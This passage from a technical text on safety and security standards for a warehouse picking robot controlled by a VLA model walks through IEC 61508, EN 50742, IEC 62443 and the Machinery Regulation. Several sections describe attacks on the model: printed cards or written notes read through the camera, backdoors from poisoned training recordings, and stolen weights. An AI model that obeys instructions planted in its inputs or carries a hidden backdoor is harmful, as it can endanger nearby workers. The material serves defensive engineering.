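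Security arguments can still refer to likelihood. Thomas (2016), in *Notions of Risk*, agrees with Ladkin that probabilities in the sense of long-run frequencies don't suit security, but thinks relative likelihoods do. For example, a break-in at your house is more likely after a mass escape from the neighbouring prison than it was the day before. Similarly, the builder can say that an attack with a stolen password became more likely when a technician left on bad terms, and can change the passwords that day without estimating a probability.

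Littlewood and colleagues defend subjective probabilities in the Bayesian sense, which don't require a long run of similar events. A supplier can coherently believe that the chance of poisoned recordings is 1 per cent, but the builder creates a problem by adding that figure to a PFH. An auditor can check the contactor's contribution against the manufacturer's tests, but the total would be only as trustworthy as the supplier's guess and would still look like a measurement.

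### Quantities the builder can still use

| Quantity | What it is good for | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| PFH from random hardware failures | Worn and defective parts, as before | Leaves out every attack |
| Common-cause share β | Heat, surges and other physical causes | Leaves out shared passwords, software and servers |
| Test hours without a failure | The failure rate in the conditions tested | Shows little about inputs that an attacker would choose |
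| Success rate of a stated attack | Comparing defences against that attack | Holds for one kind of attacker, a stated number of tries and one version of the weights |
| Effort needed for a breach | Finding the cheapest way in | Collapses when somebody publishes or sells the exploit |
| Relative likelihood of attacks | Deciding what to fix first | Can't go into a sum with a PFH |
| Number of cells that one action can reach | Limiting the worst case | Depends on a complete list of what the cells share |

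The formula 3/n also works for the success rate of an attack if n counts attempts instead of hours. If a test team attacks the cell 50 times and fails every time, the success rate is probably below 6 per cent for that team with those tools. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they won't be if the team learns along the way. The estimate also doesn't cover a better-equipped team, which might succeed on its first day.

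Counting the cells that one action can reach doesn't require an estimate of how often anyone will attack. In the fleet example, one maintenance password opened all 1,000 cells. If the supplier gives each group of 20 cells its own password and stores the passwords separately, a thief who steals one can disable 20 safety functions instead of 1,000, although the PFH of each cell stays the same.

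## How safety standards set protection levels against malicious action

The STPA-Sec analysis produced five constraints for the picking cell, but nobody can supply a rate of attacks. The builder still has to decide how strong the password, signature or lock behind each constraint must be. For worn parts, a required SIL or PL settles the equivalent question. The rules on malicious action that apply to a robot vary widely. IEC 61508 requires analysts to do little more than consider attackers, while a new European standard has a four-step scale with a list of measures for each step. Several of these rules were still in draft in December 2026.

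### IEC 61508 and its classes of AI software

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the publication date.

Both editions require the analyst to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, for every relevant phase of the system's life. The third edition adds no requirements for countermeasures. Its draft scope, which appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, excludes the security policies and services that a safety system may need, as well as the precautions that stop unauthorised people from harming it. The scope states that measures are essential once a cybersecurity assessment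 has found a reasonably foreseeable risk, but it refers to other standards, such as IEC 62443, for the measures themselves.

An analyst who adds "a dismissed technician shrinks the inner zone" to the picking cell's hazard list has therefore done most of what Part 1 specifically requires about that attack. Part 1 does not help the builder decide whether a password is enough. In a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, one participant in the standards committees predicted that many people would be unhappy because cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out". The omission can reasonably be defended, though, because about sixteen years separate the second edition from the third, and a list of approved countermeasures from 2010 would be dangerously out of date by now.

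The third edition also sorts AI software into technology classes, first set out in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The classes depend on whether engineers have methods good enough to assure the software. The examples in the table are illustrative, since a technique's class can change with its use.

| Class | Can engineers assure the software? | Example | Treatment in the draft of IEC 61508-1 |
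|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | A short decision tree that a reviewer can read in full | The standard applies |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but additional methods can fill the gap | A small network with few inputs and one narrow task | The standard applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No, because no known set of methods is sufficient | A VLA model | The software is outside the scope; a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs it |

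The computer beside the picking arm could therefore have a SIL, but the VLA model running on it could not. This supports the builder's decision to give the model no credit in the safety case.

TR 5469 also classifies uses of AI, from level A, where the AI is part of the safety function, to level D, where it is separate enough to have no effect on that function. Level C covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. The builder would like to claim level D, but level C could be more accurate if an attacker can make the safety function act more often. The cell's speed monitor should rarely have to act, so a hidden fault in it might do no harm for years. An attacker who can make the VLA model command excessive speed can expose that fault the same day, perhaps with somebody nearby.

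Anyone who wants to use class II software in a safety function depends on TS 22440, which was unfinished when the third edition went to its vote. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part of TS 22440, which contains examples. According to BSI, these include conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, as in the picking cell. This part discusses only in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

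### The robot standard and the Machinery Regulation

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which is in force, covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects robot safety. Manufacturers must assess whether a cyber threat could create a safety risk and, if so, address that risk. The standard does not define its own scale for the strength of countermeasures. A Class II robot needs performance level (PL) d whether or not its safety controller is on a network.

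The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III covers "corruption", meaning unwanted changes to a machine's software, data or signals. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

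Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The Regulation defines neither "reasonably foreseeable" nor "third parties". A dismissed technician whose password still works would probably count as a third party, and an attack by that person would probably be reasonably foreseeable. The visitor's printed card is harder to classify, but Han and colleagues have already stopped a real robot arm with a printed patch, so a manufacturer in 2027 could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

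Two other rules in Annex III support constraints from the STPA-Sec analysis. The first requires someone to deliberately operate a control to restart the machine after a stop, although in automatic mode the machine may restart by itself if that creates no hazardous situation. An automatic restart in the picking cell could create one, which is why the analysis includes constraint C-1. The second forbids changes to settings, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This agrees with C-4 but does not specify how many people must approve a change.

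For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", the Regulation also requires that the control system not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". It is debatable whether this requirement covers a VLA model whose weights change only when the supplier sends an update, but it would be sensible for any learned policy.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, under the European Union's later *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

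The AI Act's requirements include protection against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Machinery Regulation doesn't mention. However, these requirements may never apply to the picking cell's model. The new rules target AI that is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and a recital in the amending regulation excludes AI intended solely for automation from what counts as a safety function. That would change if the supplier marketed the model's slowing down near people as a protective feature.

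### The steps in EN 50742

The Machinery Regulation requires "adequate" protection but does not specify how much is adequate. EN 50742, *Safety of machinery — Protection against corruption*, is the European standard that should specify this. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites such a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft was in its formal vote. The details below come from the draft that CENELEC (2025), the European electrotechnical standards committee, sent out for comment in December 2025, so the published standard may differ.

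The designer begins with an ordinary ISO 12100 risk assessment, which should already have identified all the hazards. The designer then describes the security context, which is the protection that the machine's surroundings provide, such as a locked machine room or a plant network that outsiders cannot reach.

Next comes the threat assessment, which covers ways in which somebody could use a connection to defeat the machine's protective measures. The draft interprets "connection" broadly. It includes network cables, wireless links, card readers, power wires, cloud services and a laptop that a technician plugs in once a year. The designer deals with each weakness in an order that resembles the ISO 12100 order for hazards:

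1. Remove it, for example by disabling a test port that only the developers needed.
2. If that isn't possible, reduce it, for example by requiring a login.
3. Describe whatever remains in the instructions, so that the machine's owner can compensate for it, for example by keeping the machine off untrusted networks.

The designer then gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3, based on how much risk the function removes and how likely an attempt to defeat it is to succeed. The draft calls this likelihood the attack potential and suggests three factors for it: the skill and equipment an attacker may have (attacker capability), the time and access available for the attack (window of opportunity), and how reachable the function is (exposure level). An informative (non-binding) annex gives guidance on combining them.

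| Attack potential | Lowest SRSL for irreversible harm | Lowest SRSL for reversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the safety system is completely isolated | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 3 |

The draft forbids countermeasures that weaken a safety function. Suppose the scanner and safety controller start checking a cryptographic code on every message, which adds 50 milliseconds to the time the arm needs to halt. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 8 centimetres in that time, so the inner zone has to grow from 0.8 to 0.88 metres.

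### Leaving out the likelihood of being a target

The draft leaves out a common part of risk assessment, the likelihood that somebody will target the machine. Its stated reason is that nobody can predict whether a person will try to exploit a particular weakness. For much the same reason, Littlewood and colleagues left out how much effort attackers will spend.

The exclusion also means that a supplier can't lower the SRSL under the draft by arguing that nobody would bother to attack a machine that sorts flanges. A supplier of 1,000 picking cells doesn't know which warehouse will dismiss a technician next month and give them a motive for an attack. The disadvantage is that two identical cells with the same connections and surroundings get the same level even if one stands in a bakery's warehouse and the other in an arms factory that has received threats. The factory's owner would have to add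 any extra protection voluntarily.

The draft rules out predicting whether an attack will occur, but it doesn't apply this exclusion consistently. It describes a moderate attack potential as one where "an attack has a reasonable likelihood of occurring", and a critical one as one where an attack is almost guaranteed to occur. These phrases make more sense as statements about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Rating attacker capability also partly depends on guessing who will attack, since an assessor who imagines only bored teenagers will get a lower result than one who imagines a former employee. The designer should therefore record the assumed attacker in the threat model.

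### The measures at each level

SRSL 0 has no specific protection measures. The other levels have the following minimum requirements.

| Subject | SRSL 1 | SRSL 2 | SRSL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, programs and devices that can change something | Authenticate them | As for SRSL 1 | Authenticate each one uniquely |
| Permission for changes | Required | As for SRSL 1 | Specific privileges, for example by role |
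| Software and safety settings | Check for alteration at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | Check cryptographically at start-up and periodically |
| Start-up process | Protect and check it | As for SRSL 1 | Secure boot, for example with digital signatures |
| Messages | Check for alteration | As for SRSL 1 | Use cryptographic protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Reject values outside set limits | Also check format, type and meaning | Strict checks that take the context into account |
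| Physical tampering | Make it detectable, for example with a seal | As for SRSL 1 | As for SRSL 1 |
| Origin of safety software and settings | No requirement | Verify at installation, for example by signature | As for SRSL 2 |

At SRSL 1, a simple checksum satisfies the integrity requirement even though it protects mainly against accidents. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes when the file does. This catches a damaged memory chip, but an attacker who alters the file can often calculate a matching checksum and store that too. With a cryptographic code, the attacker would also need a secret key.

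Even SRSL 3 doesn't stop somebody with valid access. If the dismissed technician's account still works, the technician can authenticate uniquely, use legitimate privileges and shrink the inner zone. Unique accounts do make it easier for the warehouse to cancel one person's access without changing everybody's password. The draft also requires a log of changes to safety software and settings, with records kept for at least five years. The log must include at least the type of change, something that places events in order, such as a time stamp, and any deletion of the log, but it doesn't have to identify who changed the zones. C-4 is stricter than anything in the table because it requires a second person and a new measurement of the stopping distance.

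These measures mostly do not apply to the learned policy, because the draft attaches them to safety functions and their interfaces, and the VLA model performs no safety function in the picking cell. Its weights would need a signature only if the builder classed them as data that could influence safety. The builder has good reason to do so, because the draft's general rule is that connections must not lead to hazardous situations, and the scanner does not detect every hazard.

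The visitor's card is even harder to bring under the draft. The draft defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of the machine's data, but a camera that photographs a card correctly has produced correct data. The image also has the right size, format and range of brightness, so an ordinary input check would accept it. The draft also fails to cover poisoned training recordings if the supplier's own computers, which are external systems, lie outside its scope. The interface through which the weights reach the machine is within scope, but by then the supplier has signed the poisoned file.

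### An SRSL for the stop function

The picking cell's stop function can't be assigned SRSL 0 because the safety controller shares the cell network with the VLA model's computer, which also connects to the plant network. The builder has rated the injury as irreversible, so the relaxation for reversible harm doesn't apply. The level therefore depends on the attack potential of the easiest attack route.

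| Route to the stop function | Attacker capability | Window of opportunity | Exposure | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering laptop | A former technician knows the settings and the password | Whenever the laptop is within reach | Local access only | Significant |
| Cell network, through the VLA model's computer | An intruder needs to enter the plant network and know the safety controller's protocol | At any hour, from anywhere | Indirect connection to the internet | Moderate to significant |

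These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might call the network route moderate. The laptop alone would still lead to SRSL 3, because its attack potential is significant and the harm is irreversible.

The builder can also make the attack harder and then assess it again. The screen that explains why the arm has stopped only needs to receive information from the safety controller, so a simple one-way signal could replace the network connection and close that route. With a key switch on the safety controller and the key in a supervisor's safe, a stolen laptop and password would no longer be enough. The attack potential might then fall to moderate and the required level to SRSL 2. This seems better than keeping both routes open and meeting SRSL 3, because the key switch would actually obstruct the technician.

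### The IEC 62443 route

Manufacturers who already work to the IEC 62443 series, the main family of standards for industrial cybersecurity, may use it instead. The draft calls the measures above approach A and the IEC 62443 route approach B, and the two are equally acceptable. Under approach B, manufacturers follow the development process in IEC 62443-4-1, and their systems and components must meet selected requirements from two other parts of the series. The list of requirements is somewhat longer for components than for systems, but the levels are the same.

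| Subject in IEC 62443 | Security level required | Requirements selected for the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2 | 1 |
| Control of use | 2 | 3 |
| System integrity | 2 | 4 |
| Confidentiality of data | None | None |
| Restricted data flow | 1 | 1 |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 1 |
| Availability of resources | 2 | 2 |

IEC 62443 defines security levels from 1 to 4 according to the kind of attacker a system must resist. Approach B fixes the required levels in advance, so a packaging machine with one service port has to meet the same levels as a robot cell with a path to the internet. Under approach A, the robot cell might need SRSL 3, the highest SRSL. A manufacturer could therefore choose approach B to avoid the strictest measures, although the development process in IEC 62443-4-1 is demanding in other ways.

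Approach B sets no confidentiality requirement, and the measures in approach A don't cover confidentiality. This is reasonable for a press or a saw, because reading the control program injures nobody, but it leaves a gap for a VLA model, because stolen weights give an attacker white-box access.

### Whether a vulnerability can create a new hazard

EN 50742 rests on the premise that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". Exploiting a weakness can disable a guard or push a machine past its safe limits, but according to the draft, the hazard already existed and the risk assessment had identified it. IBF Solutions likewise describes the standard's purpose as keeping known safety functions effective.

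The premise holds for a mechanical press, whose ram can only move up and down. An attacker may bring it down at the wrong moment, but crushing is already on the hazard list. The premise also holds for a conventional picking robot that visits only programmed positions, provided nobody can rewrite the program.

The VLA model in the picking cell learned from recordings of many tasks before its supplier trained it on flanges. Suppose a worker leaves a can of spray lubricant on the conveyor frame. A conventional program would never reach for it, but an attacker who can type instructions could tell the VLA model to pick it up. The gripper, adjusted for steel castings, might burst the can. The spray could catch fire and burn someone well outside the scanner's zones, so stopping the arm when people approach doesn't help. The original hazard list includes collisions and trapped hands but not pressurised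 cans. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues showed that attacks of this sort are feasible, at least in simulation, by planting a backdoor in π0.

The premise is true by definition only if the risk assessment lists everything the arm could reach, grip, crush or let go of. A defender of the premise could reply that a good assessment would have included the can, which was always dangerous near a strong gripper. But analysts normally start from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and "picks metal parts out of bins" excludes most of what a general-purpose policy can do. The Machinery Regulation is less categorical than the draft standard. Its definition of "substantial modification" allows for a change by digital means that affects safety "by creating a new hazard".

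Existing safeguards will cover some unlisted motions. If an attacker makes the arm let go of a casting in mid-swing at 800 millimetres per second, 1.5 metres above the floor, the casting falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands some 0.44 metres away. The inner zone extends 0.8 metres beyond the point of danger, so the casting lands inside it, although it might roll further. But the builder has to think of the throw before checking whether the zone covers it.

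For a general-purpose policy, the premise is therefore unsafe to start from. The builder can make it roughly true by setting hard limits on the arm's working space and gripping force that the VLA model can't change, and by allowing only parts and bins within reach. These limits would make the Regulation's phrase "defined task and movement space" concrete. The fixed list of instructions in C-2 also helps, but not against a backdoor in the weights. For the hazards that remain, the builder should use each result of the threat assessment to update the hazard list.

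### Lowering the SIL for weak security

EN 50742 gives a safety function a security level alongside its performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL). *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Kosmowski et al., 2019) combines the two kinds of level. The analyst finds the required PL or SIL with a risk graph, then calculates what the design achieves from its architecture and the failure rates of its parts. The analyst also uses the IEC 62443 requirements to determine a security level for the part of the control system that contains the function. If security is too weak, the analyst assigns the function a lower PL or SIL than the calculated one.

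Making a SIL claim depend on security has some merit. It prevents a builder from claiming SIL 2 for a stop function that anyone on the plant network could switch off, and safety engineers who might ignore a security report will notice a missing SIL.

The adjustment has no basis as a statement about failure rates, though. The stop function in the picking cell has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 range. Suppose that weak security lowers it to SIL 1, which covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The lower grade would be correct only if attacks added between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. For a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, this means one successful attack every 27 to 625 years, and nobody has evidence for such a range. The function still provides SIL 2 protection against worn contactors, but it doesn't provide even SIL 1 protection against a technician who has the password.

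The adjustment could also lead builders to fix the wrong thing. A builder who loses one level for weak security could buy better hardware, raise the function to SIL 3 and still have SIL 2 after the deduction. The function would then formally meet the required grade, but the technician could still shrink the inner zone.

A security level is justified as a condition for claiming any SIL. If the stop function falls short of its required SRSL, the builder may not claim SIL 2 until the weakness is fixed, however good the contactors are. EN 50742 fits this arrangement because it doesn't change the SIL calculation. The picking cell's stop function then has to meet both PL d and either SRSL 3 or, with the key switch and the one-way signal, SRSL 2. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other.

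## IEC 62443 zones and security levels applied to a robot

The draft EN 50742 lets a manufacturer use IEC 62443 in place of the draft's own measures, but it fixes the required security levels in advance for every machine. A builder who applies IEC 62443 in full divides the picking cell into zones and chooses levels for each one. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), a survey, calls the series the most relevant international standard for robot security. The parts that matter most here date from 2013 to 2020, before anyone sold robot arms controlled by VLA models.

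### Drawing the zones and conduits

A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. The analyst puts every object, including people such as administrators, in exactly one zone and identifies all of each zone's connections. Under the rules in Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), business systems belong in different zones from industrial equipment, as do occasionally connected laptops from permanently connected equipment. Safety-related equipment also needs its own zone. If the builder can't separate it, the whole zone containing it counts as safety-related.

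That last rule is a problem in the picking cell, because the safety controller and the VLA model's computer share the cell network. In a single zone, the model's computer would need the same protection as the safety controller. The builder can avoid this by taking the safety controller off the network and using the one-way signal to the status screen instead. The cell then has seven zones: the cameras, the VLA model's computer (the policy zone), the motion controller, the safety controller with its scanner and power cut-off, the plant's update server, the operator station (the worker's tablet and the status screen) and the engineering laptop. The cameras get their own zone because they hang in the open, while the model's computer can stand in a locked cabinet.

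| Conduit | From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Cameras | Policy zone | Images |
| Order | Operator station, warehouse order system | Policy zone | Instructions from the fixed list in C-2 |
| Motion | Policy zone | Motion controller | Motion targets; joint positions in return |
| Update | Supplier's cloud server, through the update server | Policy zone | Signed weights; pictures and logs in return |
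| Settings | Engineering laptop | Safety zone | Zone and speed settings, while a supervisor's key is turned |
| Status | Safety zone | Operator station | The reason for a stop, one way only |
| Stop | Safety zone | Motor drives | Stop signal and speed limit, on separate wires |
| Maintenance | Robot maker | Motion controller | Firmware, while a technician holds the link open |

The last column is the builder's own work. According to *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a security level is a target for a zone but does not by itself select a rule for what may cross the boundary, and guidance on building conduits is thin.

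### Seven requirements and four kinds of attacker

IEC 62443 sorts its technical measures under seven foundational requirements.

| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Example in the picking cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Knowing which person, program or device is connecting | Each technician has a personal login |
| 2. Use control | Limiting what each of them may do | The tablet can order parts but can't load weights |
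| 3. System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | The model's computer checks the signature on new weights |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Keeping information from outsiders | The update server stores the weights encrypted |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Dividing networks and blocking unneeded traffic | No message can travel from the policy zone to the safety controller |
| 6. Timely response to events | Recording and reporting what happens | A change to the scanner's zones alerts a supervisor |
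| 7. Resource availability | Keeping the system working under load or attack | A flood of messages doesn't stall the motion controller |

For each requirement, the builder picks a security level (SL) defined by the kind of violation the zone must resist. Braband lists the definitions.

| SL | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | | | | |
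| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Few | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The seven levels, written in order, form an SL vector. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, and some can't be ranked against each other, since one zone may need stronger logins and another stronger encryption. The draft EN 50742 selects levels from IEC 62443 for a whole machine, and these form the vector (2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2), with 0 for the missing confidentiality requirement.

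Braband suggests finding a zone's vector step by step. The analyst sets all seven levels to 1, assesses each threat as if the SL 1 measures were in place, raises the levels that would help against any threat still too serious, and repeats the assessment. Starting from 1 adds little work for a safety system. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* counts 41 requirements at SL 1 in Part 3-3 of the series. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice.

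For the safety zone, the first threat is the dismissed technician, who acts on purpose and knows industrial controls, so the levels for authentication and use control rise to 3. An intruder on the VLA model's computer might forge a message to the safety controller, so integrity and restricted data flow also rise to 3. Altered settings could go unnoticed for weeks, so response to events rises to 2. Flooding the controller would only stop the arm, but workers may start to bypass the scanner if false stops continue all day, so availability also rises to 2. Confidentiality stays at 1, because a visitor with a tape measure could find out most of what the zone settings reveal. The result is (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2). In the second round, the builder should check for side effects. For example, a stricter login must not delay the release that frees a trapped hand.

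| Zone | Target vector | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | (2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) | Somebody could plug in a device that replays old images, or use the pictures to time an attack |
| Policy | (2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1) | Attackers gain from both stealing and swapping the weights |
| Motion controller | (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1) | Altered motion targets disturb VLA models more than other altered data |
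| Safety | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2) | It protects people whatever the other zones do |
| Update server | (3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1) | It holds the weights and can pass a bad file to every cell in the warehouse |
| Operator station | (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | A wrong instruction can endanger a worker, but C-2 limits what it can send |
| Engineering laptop | (3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1) | It can shrink the scanner's zones |

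Another assessor could reasonably set several of these numbers one higher or lower. Part 3-2 also requires targets for conduits, and a simple choice is to give each conduit the target of the zone it leads into. The settings conduit leads into the safety zone, so it would then have to meet that zone's vector.

The policy zone's security level of 3 for confidentiality is unusual. Braband observes that confidentiality often plays a minor role in safety systems and that encrypting everything can complicate testing and maintenance. This reasoning is sound for the safety controller, but an attacker who copies the VLA model's weights gains white-box access to it.

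### Targets, products and installations

The vectors above are target levels (SL-T), set by the risk assessment. A capability level (SL-C) is the highest level a product can provide when configured correctly. An achieved level (SL-A) is the level the finished installation provides. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), defines requirements for capability levels only, so buying a product with the right capability level doesn't guarantee that the zone reaches its target.

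Manufacturers also leave out information when they report a capability as one number. exida, a company that certifies industrial products, explains that a device certified to SL 1 meets all the SL 1 measures and may reach SL 2 or 3 on some of the seven requirements. Suppose the picking cell's scanner has the capability (1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2). Its certificate would state SL 1, though it falls short of the safety zone's targets only on its weak login, by two levels, and on use control, by one. The builder could make up the difference by blocking the scanner's service port, so that settings reach the scanner only through the safety controller, which has stronger checks.

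An installation can also achieve a lower security level than its products support. If the commissioning technician leaves the factory password on the safety controller, the zone may not achieve even SL 1 for authentication. Manufacturers' security claims may soon become easier to check. In March 2026 the European committee CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to Part 4-2, which covers components. It would add an evaluation method and acceptance criteria for the individual requirements.

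### SL 2 and SIL 2

Safety integrity levels (SILs) and IEC 62443 security levels (SLs) measure different things, though Braband suggests that IEC 62443 may have four levels because most safety standards do. SIL 2 is defined only by a frequency, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, while SL 2 is defined only by a type of attacker, one with simple means, few resources, generic skills and little motivation.

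The picking cell's stop function could therefore meet SIL 2 with no password on the safety controller. It might also fall short of SIL 1 because of a badly worn contactor, even if no attacker could enter the controller. If somebody publishes a way past the controller's login, the zone's achieved SL drops that day, but the PFH stays at 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Each safety integrity level (SIL) is ten times stricter than the one below. exida describes a similar tenfold step between security levels (SLs) as a way to think about them, but adds that nobody has yet developed and vetted a practical method for quantifying them. A claim that SL 3 is ten times as secure as SL 2 therefore can't be tested.

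A function's SIL does not determine the SL its components need, although the similarity between the two grades could mislead a builder into matching them. The stop function needs SIL 2 because the injury would be serious and workers step up to the bins every ten minutes. Its zone needs SL 3 for logins because a likely attacker has worked with industrial controls.

### A draft formula that multiplied rankings

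In 2015, a draft of Part 3-2 offered a shortcut from risk to security level. The analyst rated the likelihood L of each threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact I from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then calculated

R = L · I

CRRF = R / 4

SL-T = min{4, ⌊CRRF − ¼⌋}

The cyber security risk reduction factor (CRRF) is the risk R divided by the tolerable risk, 4, so it shows how many times larger the risk is than the tolerable level. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If the builder rates the technician's attack as possible (3) and critical (5), R is 15 and CRRF is 3.75. Subtracting a quarter leaves 3.5, which rounds down to SL 3.

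| Score R | 1 to 4 | 5, 6 or 8 | 9, 10 or 12 | 15 or 16 | 20 or 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-T | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The draft labelled its risk matrix and formula as examples, but Braband thought the surrounding process made them a blueprint. He objected, among other things, that the draft doesn't justify 4 as the tolerable risk. It also gives SL 0 to a remote threat with a major impact (1 × 4), which would leave a safety system without protection even against casual mistakes.

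Multiplying the ratings is a more basic error, because they are ordinal and rank the classes without measuring the distances between them. If the committee had labelled the classes A to E, nobody would try to multiply B by C. Suppose, using invented amounts, that each step on either scale means a factor of ten, so that a remote event happens once in 10,000 years and a certain one every year, while a trivial impact costs €1,000 and a critical one €10 million.

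| Threat | Expected loss per year | Score R | SL-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote and critical | €1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Unlikely and major | €1,000 | 8 | 1 |
| Possible and moderate | €1,000 | 9 | 2 |
| Remote and major | €100 | 4 | 0 |
| Unlikely and minor | €10 | 4 | 0 |

The first three threats are equally bad but receive different levels. The last two have the same score, although one is ten times as costly. In a typical example of such scoring from other standards, Braband finds that risks differing by a factor of almost a thousand can get the same score.

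The formula also produces one number where IEC 62443 needs seven. A builder who copied the technician's SL 3 into all seven places would get (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) and spend money keeping the scanner's readings secret, which does nothing to stop the technician. The number also expresses how much to reduce a risk, whereas an SL elsewhere in the series describes an attacker. Primatech's *How Should Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Be Performed?*, a consultancy's note on the draft, also objects to the draft's reliance on risk matrices, which many risk analysts advise against.

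Under the published 2020 edition, the analyst still works from threats through likelihood and impact to a target level, but the standard doesn't prescribe the formula. It requires a target level, either one value or a vector, for every zone and conduit. Its risk matrices, which come in several sizes, are only examples in a non-binding annex, so the builder can use Braband's method and comply. Getting from a risk rating to a kind of attacker still takes judgement.

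The 2020 edition of IEC 62443-3-2 counts the attacker's motivation and the attractiveness of the target among the factors in likelihood, but the draft EN 50742 leaves them out. Two identical picking cells could therefore get different target security levels under Part 3-2 and the same SRSL under EN 50742.

### A healthy camera and a printed card

Suppose the builder meets every target. Each camera authenticates itself and adds a cryptographic code to each image, and the policy zone rejects any image without a valid code. A visitor can still attack the robot by leaving a printed card in a bin. The camera photographs the card, and the image reaches the VLA model unaltered and with a valid code. These checks don't stop the attack because the conduit begins at the camera and the attacker acted in front of it.

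| Attack | Where it enters | Can a control on the conduit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card or written note in a bin | In front of the camera | No |
| Laser aimed at the lens | In front of the camera | No, because the camera sends a genuine picture of the glare |
| Interference on the camera's cable | In the camera conduit | Yes, if the image already carries its code when it enters the cable |
| Swapped weights | In the update conduit | Yes, by checking the signature |
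| Poisoned training recordings | At the supplier, before the update conduit | No, because the supplier signs the poisoned model |

A written note could also bypass the control on the order conduit. C-2 limits that conduit to a fixed list of instructions, but the camera conduit has no such list. A model that follows text in its images, as the one steering a small test vehicle did, could therefore receive an instruction through the camera conduit.

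Part 3-2 requires a list of access points, so the builder could include the camera's field of view as an entrance to the cell, but the standard's requirements would then have little effect. Authentication applies to people, programs and devices, not to a card in the camera's view. Integrity concerns unauthorised changes to a component, and the card changes nothing in the camera or the computer. A guard or a locked door can keep visitors away from the bins, but the workers who swap them need access.

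IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, links IEC 62443 to the control systems that perform a machine's safety functions. It considers how each of the seven requirements could affect such a system. Although it focuses on intentional malicious actions, it excludes deliberate changes to the hardware, such as rewiring or exchanging components, and physical bypassing of the safety control system. Taping over the picking cell's scanner or bridging two of its wires is therefore outside its scope, and the builder has to address those acts through the ordinary machine safety standards and their rules on foreseeable misuse. The card is also outside its scope, because the specification covers only threats to the safety-related controls and the VLA model isn't one of them.

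### When an attacker can rent the skill

The definitions of SL 2 to SL 4 assume that skill, money and motivation grow together. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the SL 2 attacker as an isolated individual, the SL 3 attacker as a hacker group and the SL 4 attacker as multi-disciplinary teams. A builder who expects the operator station to face nothing worse than a lone amateur can pick SL 2 for it, but that choice is sound only if lone amateurs lack expert skills.

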